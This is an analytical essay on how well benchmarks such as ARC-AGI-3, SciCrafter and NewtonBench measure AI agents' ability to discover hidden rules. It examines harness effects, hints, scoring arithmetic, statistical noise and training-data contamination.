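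Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for at most 42 grids in the record. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of a game called vc33. A model that took as many actions would lose the first five levels from its record, and then the start of the sixth, before it finished. It could keep a rule from the first five levels only by repeating it in its notes.

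OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaces an overlong conversation with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

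OpenAI sells access to these settings and recommends them to customers, so it has an interest in the result. But the Foundation found an even larger effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra in September, in which it also varied how much the model reasoned before each move.

| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's own harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
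| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a lot with the Foundation's harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct information it had lost, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. At medium effort, the adapter also cut the cost of the whole run from about $48,000 to about $19,000.

The model often kept a set of rules. ARC Prize found that Astra turned games into compact logical descriptions, with its own shorthand for the current state and the effect of each control. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the system impressive but said that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is.

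### Is memory part of the ability?

People disagree about which of the two scores is the real one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% and says the model "saturates" the benchmark. Constantin (2026) takes the opposite view in the headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

In April, the Foundation firmly opposed special harnesses. It argued that a general AI would need no outside help, just as its human testers had no preparation or tools. It had asked researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. On a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The Foundation concluded that such harnesses don't carry over to new games. But neither of these games was among the original three, so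 the Duke harness did carry over to one new game.

The comparison with human testers also supports using an adapter, because the testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next. A person who works out on level 2 that a patch changes the colour of a square still knows it on level 3, and remembers why they believe it. An adapter gives the model the same advantage. It contains no information about any game, so the model either found or already knew every rule the adapter preserves. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of whether agents can discover rules.

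The lower score, from the Foundation's harness, also measures whether the model can choose which findings to note and write them so that it can use them later. People need the same skill when they hand a project to a colleague. The harness is the same for every company, but adapters differ, so a gap between two models may come from their adapters. Outsiders also can't read the reasoning that an adapter stores. ARC Prize now publishes both results where it has them, and states in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions".

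Some harnesses go further and tell the agent how to investigate. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything seen so far, and plan its moves inside the program. In July 2026 this brought Claude models to about 99% on the public games, with a second attempt at any game that scored below 80. Such a harness supplies a method without supplying any game's rules, so an agent that succeeds only with it has not shown that it would have thought of testing its ideas.

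The competition entry in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, is a milder case. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts, which remain available when the model's working memory fills up. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Recording rejected ideas is sensible because an agent that forgets one may use more actions testing it again.

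### Playing the lamp tasks in order

SciCrafter tests carry-over more directly. Zhou and colleagues had each model work through the five levels of a family in order, keeping its experience, and also attempt every level separately.

Gemini-3-Pro passed 26.0% of runs when it played the levels in order and 15.5% when it played them separately. GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% in order and 22.0% separately, a difference of seven passes in 200 runs, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, did no better in order (10.5%) than separately (11.0%). It may have discovered too little on the early levels to help it on later ones, but these totals aren't enough to tell.

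Zhou and colleagues conclude that working through the levels in order builds knowledge that transfers to harder tasks. Gemini's totals support this more clearly than its results by level do. Each level had 40 runs, eight in each of the five families.

| Level | Passes, played separately | Passes, played in order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23 |
| 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

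Eight of the 21 extra passes are on level 1, where the agent has no earlier level to learn from, so carry-over within a family cannot explain them.

To help separate the effect from noise, Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with hints, with the helper agent that runs experiments, and with both. On level 1, the results ranged from 20 points in favour of playing in order to 12.5 points against it, so the difference was probably chance. On levels 3 and 4, playing in order was ahead by 5 to 20 points under all four conditions, so Gemini does seem to have carried something useful forward from earlier levels.

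The agent may have carried over a design rather than a rule. An agent that has built a working device for 16 lamps can reuse its building code and layout for 32, as with the plus-shaped design for Family A. Reusing a tested design saves work and prevents mistakes, so better execution could explain the gain as well as remembered discoveries could. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could keep the agent's list of rules but delete its designs in one set of runs, and do the reverse in another.

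### What a late failure means

When levels build on each other, an agent can fail a late level because of something it missed much earlier. In the invented game, a player who never noticed the change of colour fails level 3 and scores zero on every level after it, so missing a single rule is recorded as several failures.

Suppose each of five levels adds one rule, and passing a level requires that rule and all the earlier ones. If an agent has an 80% chance of finding each rule, it passes level 1 in 80% of runs, level 2 in 64% and level 5 in 33%. These rates follow the *pⁿ* formula again, with *n* counting discoveries instead of steps. The agent is equally good at finding every rule, although the decline can make the later ones look harder to find.

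The ARC score increases the effect by giving later levels more weight. If the agent always matches the human baseline when it knows the rules, its expected score depends on its chance of finding each rule as follows.

| Chance of finding each rule | Expected score on a five-level game |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

An agent that finds half of the rules it looks for scores only 12%. The very low scores of early 2026 may therefore have made the models look worse at discovery than they were, and part of the steep rise since then may come from the scoring method. Some of the rise must also come from better memory, because an agent that finds a rule and then forgets it loses as many levels as one that never found it.

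A designer can correct for this by counting only the runs that reached each level. In the example, the agent passes 80% of the time at every level it reaches, so the levels are equally hard for it. But the calculation has to be done separately for each agent. If half of the runs come from an agent that finds 95% of rules and half from one that finds 50%, the pass rate among runs that reach the level rises from 73% on level 1 to 92% on level 5. The last level seems the easiest only because the weaker agent has nearly always dropped out by then.

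SciCrafter avoids part of the problem, because an agent that fails one level can still attempt the next. But if the agent carries a false rule forward, such as the belief that the first piece of dust has a strength of 14, it can make the same mistake on each remaining level. Eight runs through five levels then give less certain results than 40 independent observations would.

Passing a late level is easier to interpret than failing one. If a game's last level requires all the earlier rules, an agent that finishes it must have had all of them available at that point. GPT-6.2 Astra could score 100% only by finishing every level of every game, so neither missing a rule nor forgetting one stopped it on any level. Whether it discovered those rules during the games depends on how much it already knew when it started.

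## Telling missing knowledge from faulty execution

The fourth premise was that a drop in success between levels shows a failure to discover. By the *pⁿ* formula, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right passes a 50-step level 60.5% of the time and a 100-step level 37% of the time, even if both require the same rules. If the next level also takes 50 steps but requires a rule that the agent finds in 60% of runs, the agent passes it 36% of the time (0.605 × 0.6). More careful building would fix the first drop, but only discovering the rule would fix the second, which is almost the same size.

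Telling the agent the rule distinguishes missing knowledge from faulty execution. Success on the level with the hidden rule then returns to 60.5%, while success on the longer level stays at 37%. SciCrafter comes close to this test, because Zhou and colleagues gave their agents several kinds of help and measured how much each one added.

### Hints, a scientist and a knowledge book

Eight models ran in the same harness, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each model attempted the 25 tasks eight times, so each score below comes from 200 runs. The agents played the levels in order and kept their experience.

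The first kind of help was a few words hinting at what to investigate. In Family A, the hints ranged from "Strong-Power-Support-Block" at level 1 to "Repeater-Signal-Regeneration" at level 5.

The second was the helper agent, which Zhou and colleagues call the "scientist". The main agent sends it a question, such as how long a stone button stays pressed. The scientist follows an eight-part template, which runs from a research question and a hypothesis to the next experiment, and records its findings in a knowledge book that both agents can read. Each entry follows its own template, with a claim, a proof, the claim's limits and an example.

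| Pass rate, April 2026 | No help | Hints | Hints and scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23.0% | 45.5% | 53.0% |
| Grok-4 | 22.5% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.5% | 42.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

These models are several generations old. The *SciCrafter* project page lists the same eight, and there seem to be no public results for newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

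Hints added between 15 and 27 points, too much to be chance for any of the models. The scientist added another 7.5 to 14 points. For a single model, chance could produce a difference of up to about 10 points between two scores. But all eight models gained, which would happen only once in 256 times if the scientist made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues interpret each gain as the size of a gap in the agent's abilities. They attribute the gain from hints to the agent's trouble noticing what it doesn't know, and the gain from the scientist to its trouble with experiments. They call the remaining failures, 36% of runs for Gemini, the "application gap", which is supposed to cover weaknesses in using knowledge, such as poor spatial reasoning.

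Gemini's results by level show where the help made a difference.

| Level | No help | Hints | Scientist | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 82.5% | 57.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 32.5% | 72.5% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 27.5% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's text says Gemini fails completely at level 4 without help, but the paper's table shows that the model passed five of 40 runs in that condition.

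### Gaps that add up to 106

Zhou and colleagues tested the template for the knowledge book separately. With hints and the scientist, Gemini passed 58.0% of runs when it could summarise findings in any format, 60.5% with a template of finding, explanation and example, and 64.0% with the template of claim, proof, limits and example. They call the choice of format critical, but the best and worst formats differ by only 12 passes in 200 runs, which could be chance, and they compared formats with only one model.

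According to an appendix, the pass rate without help and the four gaps add up to 100%. For Gemini, the gaps are 26.5 points for hints, 11.5 for the scientist, 6.0 for the better template (64.0 − 58.0) and 36.0 for application. Adding the 26.0% that Gemini passed without help gives 106%.

The formula counts the template twice. The scientist already used the best template when Gemini reached 64.0%, so the 11.5 points include the template's 6.0. For the total to be 100, the formula should credit the scientist with only the 5.5 points between 52.5% and 58.0%. The main results table leaves the template out, so the mistake doesn't affect any pass rate, but it makes the scientist's own contribution look twice as large as it was.

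### What a hint gives away

The hints are supposed to name only a topic, but some also give part of the answer. "Nested-Hub-Fanout" describes the layout expected at level 2, and "Repeater-Signal-Regeneration" strongly suggests that repeaters regenerate signals. An agent that receives such a hint may not need to run an experiment.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a hint can also help simply by prompting the agent to explore, and that the scientist may help by encouraging experiments of any kind, whatever its template contains. They describe the gaps as the marginal benefits of different kinds of help, not as clean measurements of separate abilities. They also say that other ways of dividing the task would be just as valid, and that a harness built for the purpose might do better than Claude Code.

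A hint that doesn't name the topic would show how much of the gain comes from prompting alone. For example, the agent could read that it hasn't yet tested everything that matters about the wiring. If that raised Gemini from 26% to 40%, only the remaining 12.5 points of the gain would come from naming the topic.

The benefit of one kind of help could also depend on the other. The scientist raised Gemini's pass rate by 11.5 points with hints and 9.0 points without them, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that hints can make the scientist more effective. Their results across all eight models don't support this as a general pattern, since the scientist added more with hints for four models and less for the other four, and the average difference was under one point.

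### The weight of level 5

Gemini never passed level 5 in 320 runs, counting every combination of help and both ways of playing the levels. Zero passes in fewer runs would be much weaker evidence. Each task had eight runs per condition, and an agent with a true pass rate of 37% would still fail all eight about 2.5% of the time, so zero passes in eight runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 37%. Zero passes in 40 runs lowers that limit to about 9%.

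Level 5 is therefore very hard for this model, but the zeros don't show whether the agent lacks a rule, builds poorly, or both. Even with a hint that supplied the missing rule, the agent would score zero if it still couldn't fit 64 lamps and their wires into the cube. It would also score zero if it got better at building but still lacked a rule.

Leaving out Level 5 also changes which gap looks biggest. Level 5 accounts for a fifth of all runs, so it contributes 20 of the 36 points in Gemini's application gap.

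| Gemini-3-Pro | All five levels | Levels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without help | 26.0% | 32.5% |
| Added by hints | 26.5 points | 33.1 points |
| Added by the scientist | 11.5 points | 14.4 points |
| Still failed | 36.0% | 20.0% |

The same reversal happens for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but not for the other five models. So whether the strongest models struggle more with noticing gaps or with applying knowledge depends on including a level that no agent passes. Adding a sixth level with 128 lamps that every agent failed would increase the application gap, even though the agents had not changed.

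Older figures still on the project page may explain why the workshop version called noticing gaps the primary limitation of the strongest models. In those figures, hints raise Gemini's score by 33 points, and only 31 points remain at the end.

"Application gap" is also a misleading name for what remains, because the agent may not have found every rule even with both kinds of help.

### Diagnosing a broken device

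Zhou and colleagues also tried to infer the cause of a failure from the device itself and assigned each of their 12 faulty devices to one of the gaps.

| What is wrong | Examples | Gap they assign |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks are missing, misplaced or reversed | Glass under the button, backwards repeaters | Application |
| The signal doesn't reach every lamp | A long zigzag wire, wires that end after three blocks | Experimental discovery |
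| Power doesn't flow where the layout suggests | A closed ring of wire that never points at a lamp, groups of lamps with no link to the button | Noticing what is unknown |

But the same broken device can have different causes. An agent might put glass under the button because it doesn't know that glass carries no power, or because it knows this and typed the wrong block name. The groups of lamps with no link to the button are an odd example of an unnoticed knowledge gap, since any agent that has lit a lamp knows that lamps need a power source. The agent probably just forgot a wire. Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often each mistake occurred.

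An agent's notes are better evidence of what it knew. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience in unfamiliar games, describes an agent that had to assign guests to rooms. It had recorded that an actor and a scholar must not be neighbours, and that guests with lanterns face a restriction on mirror rooms. The agent knew these rules but planned badly, placing guests one by one without reserving space until it had no safe room left for the last actor. In another game, an agent concluded from a single failed attempt that it should never combine a certain kind of gem, and stopped testing. The benchmark's labels mix finding a complete rule with acting on it successfully, so it gives no overall rate of discovery.

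*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) grades such notes with multiple-choice questions. Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules and wrote one question for each rule. A separate model answers the questions using only the agent's note, with "the note does not say" as one option. Two different reader models agreed on 91% of the answers.

The same method would work on SciCrafter's knowledge book. If the book records that repeaters work in one direction and the agent builds one backwards, the agent has probably made an execution error. If the rule isn't in the book, the agent more likely doesn't know it, though it may know things it never wrote down. DiscoveryWorld, a set of simulated science tasks from the research institute Ai2, similarly gives separate scores for completing the task, following a scientific process and understanding the discovery.

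### The missing control

Zhou and colleagues never told an agent all the rules. A two-by-two design would test agents with few or many lamps, and with the rules withheld or given. The next table uses invented numbers to show how to read the results.

| Invented pass rates | 8 lamps | 32 lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Rules withheld | 80% | 30% |
| Rules given, if knowledge is the obstacle | 85% | 80% |
| Rules given, if execution is the obstacle | 85% | 35% |
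| Rules given, if both are obstacles | 85% | 60% |

Without the rules, success drops by 50 points in every case. If giving the agent the rules shrinks the drop to five points, the agent could already build the larger device but didn't know the rules. If the drop stays at 50 points, more knowledge would not have helped. The fourth premise holds for a benchmark only if giving the agent the rules removes most of the drop.

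Comparing pass rates with and without the rules gives a rough estimate of the size of each part. If an agent finds the rules with probability *d* and then builds correctly with probability *e*, it passes *d* × *e* of the time when it has to find the rules and *e* of the time when it is given them. Dividing the first pass rate by the second gives *d*. In the case where both are obstacles, the agent's pass rate for 32 lamps is 30% without the rules and 60% with them, so it finds the rules in half of its runs and, once it has them, builds correctly 60% of the time. The formula assumes that being told a rule is as useful as finding it.

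Eight runs per cell would be far too few. In the same case, the rules help by 30 points at 32 lamps and by 5 points at 8 lamps, a difference of 25 points. With 40 runs in each of the four cells, the margin of error on that difference is about 27 points, so the difference could be due to chance. With 200 runs per cell, the margin is about 12 points.

The sheet of rules should be the same at both sizes and contain every wiring rule but no layouts. If it also showed the hub design, for instance, the agent wouldn't have to plan the layout or discover the rules. A further test could provide the layout too, to separate planning failures from building failures.

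Agents without the rules should get general advice of the same length, because any extra text can change an agent's behaviour. More information doesn't always help. *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual environments for training agents, found that including the rules in the prompt usually improved learning but made it worse in the puzzle game Minesweeper.

The harness also has to stay the same. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025), an agent that learned Minesweeper by playing and reflecting won 54% of games, while an agent that started with the rules won 26%. The second agent couldn't learn from earlier games, so its lower win rate doesn't show that the rules were useless.

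An agent that knows the rules also has more verification trials left for fixing its device, so the experiment should be repeated with a larger budget. *EviCraft* (2026), which studies how Minecraft agents cope with objects they can't see, includes a similar check, based on the reasoning that if hidden information causes the losses, most of them should remain when the agent has twice as long. It also proposes running each stage of a task alone with the necessary materials supplied. The agent should then do worse only at stages where it has to find something hidden.

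Testing an agent with each kind of help alone, with both, and with neither is not expensive or unusual. *RPMS* (2026) did this with stored rules and memories of earlier attempts on 134 household tasks. With both, the pass rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 36% to 60%. The rules alone accounted for about 15 of those 24 percentage points.

### Benchmarks that give the rules away

Several benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 have tested what happens when agents know the rules, with newer models than SciCrafter's.

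Liu included a world only if it passed this test. One model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had to reach the goal in at least eight of ten tries after reading a short statement of the rules, and in at most two of ten without it. In the worlds that passed, the model reached the goal 96% of the time with the rules and 0.6% without. A low score in these worlds therefore comes almost entirely from missing knowledge.

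The worlds award up to five marks for progress towards the goal. GPT-6 Astra averaged 4.99 when it knew the rules and 2.21 in a single try without them. When it played eight times and kept its full history, it averaged 4.57 over the last four tries, so it worked out most of what it needed. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, averaged 4.62 with the rules but only 2.13 after the same amount of practice. Luna could use the rules nearly as well as Astra, but it rarely worked them out. Liu selected worlds that are easy to play once the rules are known, so these results can't show how common execution failures are elsewhere.

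*Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared giving players the rules with giving them general advice of the same length. In its puzzles, the player draws a path across a grid without knowing which paths are allowed. Its efficiency scoring is nearly the same as ARC-AGI-3's.

| September 2026 | No extra text | General advice | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
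| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |

The two strong models lacked little except the rules, whereas the small model could make little use of them. But the score penalises every move an agent spends on experiments. With general advice alone, Opus 5 still finished 34 of 40 games and Astra finished 30, and both finished all 40 when they had the rules. They could find good enough rules on their own in most games, so much of the gain from being given the rules came from not having to look for them.

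Training improved the small model's ability to use the rules. After Ning and colleagues trained it on other puzzles of this kind, an early version scored 20.2 with general advice and 47.7 with the rules, which supports the view that poor execution had limited its performance. The test covered only the first five levels of each game, which mostly have small grids. Giving the agents the rules on the larger grids of levels 6 to 20 would complete the two-by-two design.

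*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the rules and varies the amount of work. Agents have to complete jobs on a computer or with a simulated robot while following an unusual rule, such as a particular way of filing documents. With the rule in writing, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 97% of the easy computer tasks and 59% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra passed 89% and 51%. Even the newest agents therefore succeed much less often under heavier workloads when they don't have to discover anything.

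This is even clearer in the robot tasks. After watching a video demonstration, Astra answered 98% of multiple-choice questions about the rule correctly but completed only 20% of the tasks. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than stating the rule, but a misunderstanding is unlikely to explain such a large gap. But the benchmark can't measure how well agents discover rules. Agents without the rule passed at most 8% of tasks, and they couldn't have learned by experimenting how a particular user wants documents filed.

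The main obstacle can also vary within one benchmark. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) gave agents a hint about how to represent a visual puzzle, a hint stating its rule, both or neither. With the rule, the leading models completed most attempts. But even with the rule, success on logic puzzles reached only 22%, because these puzzles require a long search through possible answers, and GPT-6 Luna reached only 17%.

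## What the agent already knows

Every test of discovery assumes that the agent doesn't know the rule when it starts. Whether a level contains a knowledge gap therefore depends on the agent. One model may have to discover a rule that a newer model already learned from its training data. For the newer model, the level tests recall and execution.

The resulting rise in scores can look like progress in discovery. If an older model finds the rule about repeaters in half of its runs and passes 60% of those, it passes 30% overall. A newer model that learned the rule in training passes 60% overall, even if it is no better at experimenting or building. The designer may have placed the level past a mechanism threshold, but for the newer model the level only adds lamps and wire, as under size scaling.

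### Redstone in the training data

Minecraft players have documented redstone thoroughly, and the rules on the Minecraft Wiki were enough to work out the plus-shaped device for 64 lamps. Zhou and colleagues argue, however, that language models know the basics but not the finer details, some of which differ between editions of the game.

This reply covers only part of the knowledge that Zhou and colleagues assign to their levels. It is more convincing for details such as the direction of dust or the exact length of a delay than for the basics, which hold in both editions: a signal stops after 15 blocks, and a repeater restores it. Zhou and colleagues give no figures on how often the models get such details wrong, though this would be easy to test.

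They also plan to randomise the rules of the world so that memorised solutions stop working. If a signal lost two units per block instead of one, it would drop from 15 to 13, 11 and so on, and run out after eight pieces of dust. The agent in Family B would then need to restore the signal at level 2, where the longest path is 12 blocks, rather than at level 4. If the signal instead lost one unit every two blocks, it would travel about 30 blocks and no level would need a repeater. The designer therefore has to recalculate the thresholds after every change. The knowledge gap may also be small, since an agent that knows signals fade can measure the new rate with one long wire.

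### Worlds without cultural knowledge

The ARC Prize Foundation avoids familiar worlds altogether. Its games don't use conventions such as green meaning "go", and the foundation keeps their informal names secret because a name could reveal the goal.

Each game must also differ from existing video games and from the Foundation's other games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical test in which the developers ask whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined. If it could, the games are probably too similar.

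This test is lenient. Suppose two games each take a 500-line program, and the programs have 400 lines in common. A combined program needs 600 lines, which is only 40% shorter than the 1,000 lines of the two separate programs, so the games count as distinct.

If the separate programs are as short as possible, the test rejects almost no pairs of games. A program that solves both games also solves each one alone, so it can't be shorter than the longer of the two separate programs, which is at least half their combined length. The test could then reject only a pair that a single program solves without any extra length. In practice it can reject more, because real programs are rarely that short and one general method may replace two long lists of moves, but passing the test is still weak evidence of novelty.

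The test also doesn't compare the games with a model's training data. Training on generated look-alikes wouldn't teach a model the rules of a new game, but it might teach it that coloured patches tend to change things and coloured walls tend to block them, which leaves less to discover.

Abstract worlds take a lot of work to produce because someone has to keep inventing new ones. The Foundation's developers often found it harder to come up with ideas than to program the games. Abstraction also removes much of what makes real research difficult, such as deciding which parts of a large body of knowledge apply.

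### Keeping the games secret

The Foundation published only 25 of its games. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves 55 more for its competition. The previous benchmark had about ten public tasks for every private one. The 25 public games are also easier than the hidden ones and leave out many of their mechanics, so practising on them should help less.

The games are hardest to keep secret when the Foundation tests commercial models, which attract the most interest. These models run on their makers' computers, so the Foundation has to send the games there. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the previous year's competition, acknowledges that tasks used in this way carry some risk of leaking. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a level requires the rule its designer had in mind.

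Keeping a test set private doesn't hide its format either. When the Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on its earlier puzzles, it sent the grids as numbers, without naming the benchmark or explaining which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and referred to 6 as magenta, both correct. The Foundation concludes that its puzzles were well represented in the model's training data. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but not that it had seen the private puzzles, since the public ones use the same colours.

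The high scores of GPT-6 Astra and its successor on the hidden games are therefore unlikely to come from memorised solutions unless games leaked. They could still come partly from practice on similar games, which a private set can't rule out.

### Facts from the last 90 days

A designer can also ask about events after the model's training. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026), a benchmark for agents that search the web, does this. Its developers first examined whether agents on an older benchmark, BrowseComp, were searching for answers or only confirming what they already believed.

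They used three diagnostics:

- **No tools.** Models answered from memory, with four tries per question. MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions right at least once.
- **No evidence.** Agents could search a fixed library of documents, but the developers had removed every document that supported the right answer. The average success rate of six models fell from 26.1% without any search to 6.2%, and MiniMax fell to 8.0%.
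- **Origin of the queries.** More than half of the searches followed up an idea that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a document. When agents did retrieve supporting evidence, they used it less than a third of the time.

The developers conclude that agents guess from memory and search for confirmation. The second diagnostic is less clear than it looks because models without tools had instructions to make their best guess when uncertain, while most models with search had instructions to avoid unsupported speculation. Some agents may have withheld a correct guess because they found no support for it, as a careful researcher would.

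The new benchmark has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new questions don't seem inherently harder. Some models' scores dropped much more than others. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, which put it below DeepSeek v3.2, which fell only from 51.4% to 37.6%.

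Recent facts are new to models only temporarily, however. Later models will train on them, and replacing the questions takes skilled writers and several rounds of checking. The method is also hard to apply to rules. Events such as earthquakes and film releases create new facts every day, but new regularities that an agent could find by experiment rarely appear.

### Physics with different laws

Designers can make up new regularities by altering known ones. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, started with 12 laws of physics and changed their operators or exponents. For example, gravity might weaken with the cube of the distance instead of the square:

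*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*³

The units of the constant *G* also change so that the equation still yields a force. An easy law has one or two changes, a medium law adds one or two more, and a hard law adds another one or two. The agent chooses inputs such as masses and distances, reads the results and submits a formula. A language model then judges whether the formula has the right structure, ignoring the values of constants.

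Each of the 108 altered laws appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent measures the law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent gets the system's other equations. GPT-5 scored highest of the 11 models, at 72.9% overall.

| GPT-5, October 2025 | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law measured directly | 92.4% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
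| Simple system | 94.4% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| Complex system | 68.8% | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The hidden law stays the same down each column, so the drop from 83.3% to 29.9% on hard laws comes from having to work it out through more layers of calculation, not from an additional unknown law. The drop from left to right is harder to interpret because hard laws are both less familiar and more complicated, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

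*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) seems to have the newest published scores. In a simple harness, Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 66.5% and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.7%. A harness that tracks each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it raised these scores to 72.1% and 53.0%. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. The altered laws have been public for a year, so newer models could have learned them in training, though these scores show no sign of it.

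*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises benchmarks of this type for leaving out the conceptual part of discovery, because they adjust familiar laws and tell the agent which variables matter. Its own worlds have unusual force laws, which agents investigate by releasing test particles and watching them move. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) adds 118 problems from ongoing research, which an agent can't solve just by recalling a textbook formula.

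In the most demanding successor, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also removed the assigned task. They put agents in simulated rooms with balls and boxes and told them only to explore freely and report what they learned. Fourteen rooms each have one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly, and one room has ordinary physics. A report counts as a discovery only if it states the law correctly and supports it with experiments.

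GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made no discoveries. In one room, a force pushes a red ball north, but any push or throw pauses the force for a while. Astra noticed the ball starting to move again, postponed its planned collision and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

The gap between Astra and the rest depends heavily on the evidence check. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of runs, close to Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the evidence check. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, is an OpenAI model like Astra, so the evaluation would be worth repeating with a judge from a different company.

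### Does a changed world punish good knowledge?

An agent that expects heavy and light balls to fall at the same rate is right in an ordinary room but wrong in one where the physics has been altered, so a low score in the altered room may partly reflect how well the agent learned real physics.

A well-founded expectation that turns out to be wrong should hurt an agent more when fewer experiments are available. Suppose an agent gives odds of 999 to 1 that gravity follows the usual law, and each measurement is 20 times as likely under an altered law as under the usual one. The agent should give the altered law a probability of 29% after two measurements, 89% after three, and 99% after four. An agent that started with odds of 9 to 1 would reach 98% after two. The better-informed agent needs about two more measurements, which matters if it can take five but hardly matters if it can take 50.

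Astra stopped after about 39 of its 100 turns on average, so it had plenty left for such measurements. In separate runs, Yang and colleagues told it that the physical laws might differ and gave it a clue about each room. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. Those rates match 7 and 12 discoveries in 42 runs each, so the difference could be chance, and the clue may have helped more than the warning about the laws. Most runs failed with or without this help, so trust in ordinary physics is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

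An agent that doubts everything would also do badly, because the ordinary room checks for unwarranted doubt. The judge rejected 36% of all reports there because they claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation.

Some agents also keep a belief after recognising evidence against it. Yu and colleagues found that this accounted for about a quarter of the failures they classified for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench. NewtonBench's standard measurements contain no noise, so one clear conflict is enough to refute even an initially sensible formula. The same fault appears in worlds where no law of physics has changed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces and found that the models sometimes settled on a wrong idea and couldn't abandon it.

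The objection still applies to short tests and to agents given no warning. Designers can measure how much it matters by varying what the agent knows in advance, as *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) does for simulated physics experiments.

### Asking before testing

A pretest checks what a model already knows. The designer asks the model about each rule in a separate conversation, where it has no access to the environment, and then scores only the levels whose rule the model got wrong. The conversation has to be separate because the questions would otherwise act as hints.

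Suppose four redstone levels each add one rule, and the model answers a question about each rule four times. The designer treats a rule as known if any of the four answers is right. The results below are invented.

| Question | Right answers | Pass rate on the level | Count the level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does dust conduct diagonally, and if not, how can a signal reach a diagonal block? | 4 of 4 | 90% | No |
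| How many pieces of dust can one signal power? | 4 of 4 | 80% | No |
| How long does a repeater delay a signal at each setting? | 1 of 4 | 60% | No |
| What happens when one powered repeater points into the side of another? | 0 of 4 | 30% | Yes |

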